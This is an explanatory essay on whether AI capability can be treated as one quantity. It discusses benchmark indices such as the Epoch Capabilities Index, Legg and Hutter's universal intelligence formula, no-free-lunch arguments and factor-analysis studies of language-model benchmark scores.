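# Is General Capability a Single Quantity for AI Systems?

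## What does it mean to treat AI capability as one quantity?

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do when people prompt it well and give it the tools a task requires. People often treat capability as a single quantity, like temperature, that every system has more or less of. They do this when they call one model smarter than another, say that a company is six months ahead of its rivals, or ask when AI will reach human level. On the opposing view, an AI system has many partly separate abilities, and no single number can summarize them because the system can be far better than any person at one and worse than a child at another.

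Capability in this sense differs from what a system tends to do. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to pick a lock may still be able to, and may do so if prompted differently. Researchers cannot observe capability directly, so they infer it, mostly from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred chemistry questions or a collection of software bugs to repair.

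Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that inferring a model's capability from its test answers always rests on a theory of what capability is, even if the tester never states one. Capability might be the model's average score. It might be a hidden ability that makes right answers more likely, in which case success on harder questions counts for more. Or it might be a set of distinct skills, with each question requiring some of them. Jo and Wilson gave eight tasks to seven openly available language models and analysed the results under each theory. The models ranked in much the same order under the first two theories, but under the second, one model with equal accuracy on two tasks got a higher ability estimate on the task with harder questions. The skill-based estimates also depended on which skills were listed. When Jo and Wilson added "world knowledge" to the list, the models' scores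 for social reasoning rose markedly, because missing knowledge could now account for some of the failures.

A capability index combines many test scores into one number to rank systems, while a capability profile lists the level of each ability separately. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a well-known index, and Sebastian Raschka, who catalogues language models, shows its totals beside the profiles they are computed from. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, based on equally weighted scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general tasks, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26 in all four categories would have the same total but twice the science score, which would matter to a laboratory looking for help with science.

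Training compute, the other figure often treated as a measure of capability, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can calculate it in advance, which makes it convenient for planners and legislators, but it involves no tests and does not directly measure what the model can do.

### When one number is enough

Take three imaginary models and two tests, each with a maximum score of 100.

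| Model | Coding | Science | Index with equal weights | Index with coding at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 55 | 57 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 75 | 77 |
| C | 90 | 55 | 72.5 | 79.5 |

B and C both beat A on both tests. A comes last whatever weights an index-maker picks, so one number is enough to identify it as the weakest model. The order of B and C depends on the weights. With equal weights, B leads by 75 to 72.5. When coding counts for 70%, C leads by 79.5 to 77. They tie at 76 when coding counts for 60%. The scores don't determine whether coding should count for more or less than that. A software company and a chemistry department would choose different weights, each correctly for its own purposes.

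The order of real models can also depend on which abilities are measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to about forty benchmarks and also publishes versions for single fields. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. (Epoch AI refits the index as results come in. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1's general score was 166 by late October 2026, still behind Astra's.) Epoch AI's methods page, *Epoch Capabilities Index*, likens the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite great skill in its own field.

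Changing the tests in an index works like changing the weights, since a test that the index leaves out has a weight of zero. In GPT-6 Astra's first days, a revision of the Artificial Analysis index lowered the model's score but raised its rank, although the model itself had not changed. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* records a score of 61 on version 4.1.1, which placed Astra eighth in a class of 202 models. Version 4.3 used a newer edition of a test of command-line work and added a test of business workflows, and Astra tied for first with Fable 5.1 at 53 points. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 59% on command-line work, against 52% for Fable 5.1, and led every model on business workflows with 69%.

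Astra comes close to outscoring its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on everything, as one would expect of a newer model. It gained 6 points overall but lost about 45 rating points on a test that draws economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took only 24 turns per task on that test, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop may therefore have less to do with what Astra can do than with how soon it tends to stop, and a benchmark score alone does not separate the two.

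The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think a cleverer formula could not settle the order of B and C. They imagine someone listing all the types of task, weighting them, measuring a system on each, and combining the results with a rule that marks down any system with a serious weakness. The formula might put a system's intelligence at 3.56. Another formula, about as plausible, would give a very different figure, and there would be no principled way to choose between them. This is a strong objection to ranking models that, like B and C, are each better than the other at some tasks. It does not affect the ranking of A below B, which every sensible formula preserves. How much the objection matters in practice therefore depends on how often real models differ in the way B and C do, and by how much.

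### Three claims that go by one name

People who say that capability is one quantity may mean any of three things, and the three need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that one number fairly summarizes how models differ on the tests they have already taken. If this holds, someone can estimate most of a model's separate results from its index score alone, without large errors. Crossings like that of B and C can still happen, provided they are small compared with the gaps between weak and strong models.

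Under the stronger prediction claim, the number also forecasts results on tasks that weren't used to compute it. Suppose A, B and C now take a test in contract law. If the claim is true, B and C should beat A on that test too, and their index scores should predict by how much. Forecasters and regulators usually need this claim, since both care about work that no benchmark covers.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. This is a reason not to infer from a high index score that a model is fit for a job. It is weaker evidence that index scores fail to predict performance, because an index could rank the six models correctly for office work without showing what score the work requires. A proper test of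 prediction would compare the models' ranking on the index with their ranking on the real tasks.

The strongest claim is that a single underlying ability produces the scores, so a model does well at coding and at science for the same reason. In the strict form of this claim, both scores rise with that ability and depend on nothing else, so the model with more of it must score higher on both tests. B and C in the table could then rank in opposite orders on the two tests only through measurement error. If the reversal persisted over repeated testing, it would refute the strict form. A looser form allows such reversals because it includes smaller special abilities beside one large shared ability.

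One number can summarise benchmark scores well even if no single ability produces them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and each must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything. In both worlds, new models beat old ones across the board, and the tables of benchmark scores look the same to a first approximation. One number would summarise either table well, so finding that it does is no reason to believe in one world over the other.

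The deep and contingent worlds differ in what happens to abilities that nobody has worked on. Suppose a developer stops collecting training material for contract law but continues with everything else. The model's legal skill would keep rising with its other abilities in the deep world but stall in the contingent world, where an index score that had predicted legal skill for years would stop predicting it. A forecaster relying on past correlations could not tell from the index alone that this had happened.

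### Where the idea is at work, and who rejects it

Several practices treat AI capability as one quantity. Legal compute thresholds attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, using compute as a proxy for capability. Estimates of "effective compute" multiply training compute by the gain from better methods, which puts models of very different design on one scale. Forecasts of a single date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches people across most mental work, assume that the relevant abilities arrive together or that some total of them crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces the model as the world's most intelligent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart their systems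 become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Enforcing such an agreement would require some way to measure the size of a step.

Altman also put the general idea into a formula in the essay *Three Observations* (February 2025), where he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he chiefly meant training compute, data, and the computation a model uses while answering. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Going from 100 to 1,000 units therefore adds as much as going from 10 to 100, although it takes ten times as many additional units. Altman claimed that the economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows faster than exponentially, and concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. In the same essay, he predicted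 that a software engineering agent will be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others". He evidently sees no conflict between uneven abilities and a single scale, and there is none if he only needs the scale to be a fair summary of those abilities.

In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the writer Mike Brock (2026) argues that nobody has justified describing intelligence in amounts. Following the psychologist Joel Michell, he counts an attribute as a quantity only if its instances can be both ordered and added, as two one-metre planks laid end to end make two metres. Showing that an attribute has this structure is a separate scientific task from building an instrument that assigns numbers to it, and Michell charged that psychology skipped it. Brock uses the example of the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and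 about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard, so the steps show order but not amount. Brock sees the same defect in IQ scores and in the habit of grading models as preschoolers or high-school students and extrapolating from those grades.

The argument works well against Altman's formula, because "linearly increasing" means nothing until somebody shows that the steps are equal. One could save the formula by counting each tenfold increase in resources as one step of intelligence, but it would then be true by definition rather than a discovery. The argument is weaker against rankings, which don't need equal steps. The Mohs scale ranks minerals well without them, and an index that only ranked models could still summarise past results and predict new ones.

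Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the ranking itself. They reject what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, in one order from less to more intelligent. They take general intelligence to be the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they see no neutral way to weigh those goals and environments against each other. If every pair of AI models looked like A and B, Brock's complaint would still apply, but theirs would be much weaker as an objection to comparing those models.

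## Can a single measure of general ability be defined?

A single measure of general ability can be defined, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed experts' informal definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula that scores any agent, whether a program, an animal or a person, between 0 and 1. The formula needs weights, and most of the theoretical objections to a single measure concern how those weights are chosen.

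### The formula for universal intelligence

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best policy with fair coins is to guess one every time, but if the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, capped at 1. The sum runs over E, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that respect this cap, including chess and infinitely many pointless puzzles.

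Equal weights on an infinite list would add up to infinity, so some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. An environment's Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, while a 20-bit one has a weight of about one millionth, so perfect play in the 20-bit environment adds about a thousandth as much to the score.

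Their justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of intelligence, and agents that have it score higher under their weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition. The justification is indeed incomplete, since preferring simple explanations improves average performance only if simple environments are common or count for more, and here they count for more by Legg and Hutter's own choice.

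The resulting ranking is sensible in easy cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can play only one fairly complex game. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward, and repeats the best one nine times out of ten, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for signals from human senses. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment, but they suggested estimating the score from a large sample of randomly generated environments.

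The formula works like the index for models A, B and C. It adds up a profile, in this case an infinitely long one, using weights that somebody fixed beforehand.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter define K relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. That difference is negligible for the complexity of a very long string, but it can greatly affect the intelligence score because K is in the exponent of each environment's weight. A 20-bit difference multiplies or divides the weight by about a million.

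Suppose one agent masters only environment X and another masters only environment Y. If X takes 3 bits to describe and Y takes 6, the X specialist scores 1/8 and the Y specialist scores 1/64. On a machine with a built-in command for Y, X might take 6 bits and Y 3, and the two agents' scores would swap.

Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed how large it can be. The paper studied AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to get the highest possible score on its own reference machine. One can define an environment in which AIXI's first action brings zero reward for ever and any other first action brings full reward for ever. If this environment gets 99% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent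 that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99. Another choice of weights brings any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter call the intelligence score "entirely subjective".

B's lead over A holds for any choice of weights, but they also proved that no agent has such a lead over another when all computable environments are included. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one agent's action forever and never rewards the other's, and another environment does the reverse.

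These traps are deliberately contrived. Leike and Hutter describe the machines behind their main constructions as unnatural, and an evaluator who put 99% of the weight on a trap for one agent would convince nobody. But researchers have not found a definition of "natural" that singles out one machine. Requiring the machine to translate easily to and from a standard machine would still leave the choice of standard machine to be justified. Markus Müller tried to derive the weights from how easily machines simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution. It remains unknown whether reasonable machines would rank real agents very differently. No theorem rules this out, and the order of closely matched agents may well depend on which machine is chosen.

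### No free lunch

Equal weights are at least possible when the list of problems is finite. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), by David Wolpert and William Macready, considers methods that search for good values of an unknown function by trying one input after another. It shows that when all possible functions are averaged with equal weight, all methods that never repeat an input do equally well.

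An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box holds a prize (1) or nothing (0), so there are eight possible arrangements. Two searchers may each open two boxes. One, the sweeper, opens box 1 and then box 2. The other, the jumper, also starts with box 1, then opens box 2 if box 1 held a prize and box 3 if it did not.

| Boxes 1, 2, 3 | Sweeper's prizes | Jumper's prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
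| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The jumper gains in one arrangement what it loses in another. Any other rule would also total 8, because whatever the first box contains, each unopened box holds a prize in half of the remaining arrangements. The tie depends on counting all eight arrangements equally. If a lone prize never lies in the middle box, the third row no longer counts and the jumper wins 8 to 7.

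Some critics argue that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes all problems are equally likely, an assumption their formula doesn't use. They are right, and the assumption doesn't hold for real problems either. Most possible functions have no pattern, while speech, weather and proteins have a lot. But one method is better than another only given some view of which problems come up or matter, and the theorem doesn't help us choose that view.

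Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue for a stronger conclusion, that no feasible system can be good at everything computable, because finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This is a sound reason to doubt that any real system could excel at everything. But a system that concentrates on the tasks with the most weight can still be scored, and any high scorer on Legg and Hutter's measure would have to concentrate in this way.

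### Measuring difficulty or learning instead

A plain average also involves a choice, because it treats every question as equally informative, as Jo and Wilson point out. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) objects that an average can give the same score to a model that fails only the hardest tasks and one that fails only trivial ones. It proposes plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty, and calling the model more general the more tightly its successes cluster along the difficulty scale.

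The proposal captures a difference that the average misses, but it can't measure ability by itself. If a weak model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond, and a strong model solves everything up to difficulty 10, the weak model is about 32 times as general under Dhar and colleagues' formula, even though the strong model can do everything the weak one can. Somebody also has to decide what counts as difficult, since walking is easier than chess for a person but harder for a computer.

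In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks, which measures how efficiently a system learns rather than what it can do. A program may play a game well because its builders supplied the strategy or because it practised an enormous amount, and Chollet counts neither as intelligence. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. Suppose two programs with equal starting knowledge reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 100 practice games and the other after 100,000. A skill test would rate them equal, but Chollet's measure would rate the first much higher.

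Developers can raise a system's benchmark scores by giving it more practice. Chollet's measure addresses this weakness by scoring how efficiently a system learns, but it still requires a choice about how to weight different tasks. If one program learns a card game in 10 hours and a language in 40, and another takes 40 hours to learn the game and 10 to learn the language, which program is the better learner depends on how much weight each task gets. Chollet acknowledges this. He applies his measure to a stated scope of tasks, describes human intelligence as general only in a limited sense, and recommends human intelligence as the benchmark for progress.

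Goldfeder and colleagues keep the emphasis on speed of learning but drop the human benchmark. Their proposed goal is a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. But timing a learner also requires choosing tasks, and they do not specify what makes a task useful.

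### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, made the same case more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025, when he was leaving Meta. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He said that "we suck" at chess, for example, because we lack the memory to explore enough possible moves.

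Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of thing it is learning. He used "general" to mean that a system's architecture is, in theory, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory", as well as enough data. He said that human brains and AI foundation models both come close to this. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all.

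Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people, with their finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Counting the rules that a brain might have to learn supports them. Ten yes-or-no signals can occur in 1,024 combinations, and a rule that gives a yes or no answer to each combination can be written in so many ways that the total has more than 300 digits. No brain could learn more than a negligible share of those rules. But this count gives every rule the same weight, as the no-free-lunch theorem does, and nearly all of the rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn.

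Hassabis's criterion is no better as a basis for a scale, because it sets aside time and memory. A system that learns a language in a week and one that needs a million years both pass. Both men accept that finite minds specialise, so much of their disagreement is about whether people can learn a wide enough range of things to be called "general". Resolving that would not settle whether one number can rank two systems.

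### Many services instead of one system

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI would be a single system. Under an alternative he called comprehensive AI services, developers would build many separate services, each for a bounded task such as translation or circuit design, and automate much of the work of developing new ones. Together, the services could do as wide a range of work as one general agent, and take on new kinds of work as needed, without any one of them being general.

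If AI develops in this way, testing each service separately would produce low general scores, like Deep Blue's, and miss what the services can do together. The collection could still be scored as a whole, because Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't limit what is inside an agent. A thousand specialists behind one dispatcher would count as a single agent. Drexler's argument therefore doesn't rule out a single measure, though it is a reason not to judge what AI can do from the best individual model.

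### Which objections apply to every single measure

The reference-machine problem, the no-free-lunch theorems and the choice of scope in Chollet's definition are objections only to a measure without chosen weights. A weighted measure is still possible, provided that whoever builds it states the weights and can defend them. Statisticians measure inflation this way, weighting the price of each item, such as rent or bread, by how much households spend on it. There is no equally obvious way to choose and weight tasks for AI.

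Loss of detail is the only problem that affects all single-number measures, whatever their weights. Two systems with different ability profiles can have the same total. This counts against using one number as a full description of a system, but not against using it to rank systems.

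## How much of the difference between AI models does one score capture?

Researchers can measure how much detail a single score loses by checking how well it reproduces the test results it came from. In the studies so far, a single score accounts for between half and about four-fifths of the variation in language models' benchmark scores, depending on the models, the tests and the method. It reliably separates weak models from strong ones but is much worse at ranking the strongest.

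### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A plain average is a poor way to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Testers rarely run old models on new benchmarks, and new models score close to the maximum on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. To put the models on one scale, it adapted item response theory, which is used in educational testing to compare students who sat different exams. The ECI uses the same approach.

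Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model's expected score on a benchmark rises with its capability along an S-shaped curve. The score stays near 0% for models that are far too weak, reaches 50% where capability equals difficulty, and levels off near 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, a model with a capability of 150 is 10 points above the difficulty. Multiplying that by the slope gives 1, which the formula converts to an expected score of 73%. A model at 130 should score 27%. Going from 150 to 170 raises the expected score from 73% to 95%, but going from 170 to 190 adds only 4 percentage points, so strong models get similar scores on an easy benchmark even when their capabilities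 differ.

The slope sets how sharply the curve climbs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. To get from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing between models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can distinguish between models over a wider range.

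The same formula links models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model has taken only test X, a new model only test Y, and a third model both. Each test has a slope of 0.1, and X has a difficulty of 140.

1. The old model scores 27% on X, which puts it at 130.
2. The third model scores 73% on X, which puts it at 150.
3. The third model scores 27% on Y, so Y must have a difficulty of 160.
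4. The new model scores 73% on Y, which puts it at 170.

The new model is therefore 40 points ahead of the old one, and the formula predicts that the old one would score about 5% on Y. In practice, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. This chain of comparisons depends on the third model being equally good at both kinds of test. If it were unusually good at what Y measures, Y would look too easy and the new model's capability score would be too low. Such errors partly cancel out when many models link each pair of tests. Ho and colleagues also left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

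The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures every other model against those two. The current fit is larger than the original, with 59 benchmarks and 264 models according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI gives each score a 90% range, and neighbouring models' ranges often overlap. Among earlier leaders, the range is 140.9 to 143.7 for OpenAI's o1, 142.6 to 147.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 145.3 to 148.5 for OpenAI's o3. All three ranges are wider than the two points that separated GPT-6 Astra from Claude Fable 5.1.

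Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On any one benchmark, a ten-point rise always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor (about 2.7 at a slope of 0.1), but this follows from the choice of curve. Stretching the top half of the scale and adjusting the curves to match would reproduce exactly the same benchmark scores. Brock's complaint about unproven equal steps therefore applies to the ECI when people read it as an amount.

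### Where the index goes wrong

The formula assumes that one number captures a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They adopted the assumption because it was the simplest to try, then compared the fitted scores with the real ones. The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in models' scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on benchmarks with more than 40.

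Some of the errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than expected and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

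Those percentages describe scores that were used in the fit, so they support only the claim that one number summarises past results. Ho and colleagues also tested whether the capability score predicts a model's time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They fitted the relation between the two on about 60% of METR's models and checked it on the rest. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75% by itself, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Combining benchmarks clearly improved the prediction, although METR's tasks are largely software work, which the index already covers.

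The index is much less informative about fields that few of its benchmarks cover. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, it included so few cybersecurity benchmarks that 34 had to be added to build a cyber version. The mathematics and software versions use only benchmarks already in the general index. They keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from that index and recalculate the models' capabilities from the field's results alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. The versions can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch AI scales each version to rise at the same pace as the general index.

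The ECI also weights benchmarks, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both would make it count roughly twice, without adding new information about any model.

### Correlations and components

Researchers can also look for a common dimension without assuming an S-curve. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns to get a correlation matrix. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For models A, B and C from the earlier example, the order is C, B, A on coding and B, C, A on science, so the rank correlation is 0.5.

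Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The small gap suggests that a coding test predicts a model's rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test does. Still, if scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that about 23% of pairs of models would swap places between two tests.

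The figure also depends on which models are in the table. Without A, the correlation between coding and science falls from 0.5 to −1, because the two tests rank B and C in opposite orders. Epoch AI's data have a similar weakness. Some pairs of benchmarks share only five models, and METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two the same way. If a buyer compares only this month's releases, the correlation between tests will probably be lower than 0.73.

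Principal component analysis summarizes the whole matrix in a few numbers. The first component is a sum of the test scores, weighted so that the models' totals vary as much as possible. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A given share of the variance is more impressive when there are more tests. If the tests are unrelated, the first component takes half of the variance when there are two tests but only about 2.5% when there are forty. With forty tests, it would reach 51% if every pair correlated at 0.5.

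Epoch AI found that the first component held about half of the variance in the data behind the ECI. All its weights were positive and fairly even. GPQA Diamond had the largest, at 0.30, and the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath had 0.19. A model can therefore score high on this component only by doing well on many tests. Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than complete testing would.

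Random numbers also produce some components that are larger than others. To find out which components are larger than chance would make them, statisticians use parallel analysis:

1. They fill many tables of the same shape with random numbers.
2. They calculate the components of each random table and note their typical sizes.
3. They keep only those components of the real data that are larger than their random counterparts.

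Epoch AI's first component was clearly larger than noise, the second was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise. The second had positive weights for tests of operating a computer and doing simulated office work, and negative weights for tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

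The statistical evidence for Claudiness is weak, and the errors that Ho and colleagues found add little support because they come from essentially the same data. Newer models provide better evidence, since Fable 5.1 leads Astra in software engineering despite having a lower general score. Claudiness is small compared with the general component, but it is large enough to determine which of two leading models is better for a given job.

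### One factor, three or eight

Factor analysis is closely related to component analysis, but a factor includes only the variation that several tests share, while a principal component also includes variation specific to a single test. Three studies applied factor analysis to language models and found different numbers of factors.

| Study | Models | Tests | How they chose the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
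| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis | One general factor, later joined by a smaller one |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three factors |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold | Eight factors |

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that language models' scores on all 12 tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, versus the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for people on mental tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. But a statistical model with only that factor fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac got an acceptable fit only after adding a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and allowing extra correlation within three pairs of tests. All 12 tests used text, and many came from a single collection of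 exam questions, which probably made the general factor look stronger.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports three factors, comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively. Language modelling here meant predicting the next piece of a text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at this prediction. With only 29 models, the overall fit was poor, although a second statistical method also gave three factors.

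In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) labelled their eight factors as skills, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. They found the same eight after removing 30% of the models at random, but they do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for when to stop counting components. For example, ten tests might have components with the sizes below, on a scale where each test contributes 1 to the total.

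| Component | Size | Running total | Typical size in random tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 50% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 62% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 81% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 87% | 0.9 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.3 together | 100% | 3.7 together |

Parallel analysis keeps one component, because only the first is larger than its random counterpart. Kaiser's rule keeps the three components larger than 1, on the reasoning that a useful summary should carry more than a single test does. Explaining at least 85% of the variance takes five. The Hull method, which Burnell and colleagues used, weighs the better fit from each extra factor against the added complexity. Neither Kaiser's rule nor the 85% threshold accounts for noise. On the purely random tables, Kaiser's rule would keep four components and the 85% threshold would keep eight. Ilić and Gignac cite research in which parallel analysis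 gave the wrong number about a quarter of the time.

Analysts also choose how to describe the factors they keep. Model B's results can be written as 80 for coding and 70 for science, or as an average of 75 with a gap of 10. The two descriptions contain the same information, but only the second has a general dimension. Factor analysts make a similar choice when they rotate their factors, which re-expresses them without changing how well they fit the data. Maimon and colleagues assumed their eight factors were uncorrelated, which tends to spread whatever all the tests share across those factors. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate, and found a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. Neither result rules out a large general factor.

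A better test is how well each structure predicts answers that were not used to fit it. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six structures on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Given one right and one wrong answer, a single general factor assigned the right answer a higher probability of being correct 90% of the time. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%. Separate factors with no general one also reached 95%, but they were the worst of the six at reproducing the correlations between benchmarks. Two more flexible structures, which let the separate factors correlate, reached only 73% and 77%, a sign that they had fitted noise.

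So the general factor removes most errors of this kind, and the benchmark-specific factors halve those that remain. *SkillEval* (Arda and Zheng, 2026) reached a compatible result with 3,811 models and 9,523 questions. Profiles of separate skills predicted answers to unseen questions more accurately than average scores did.

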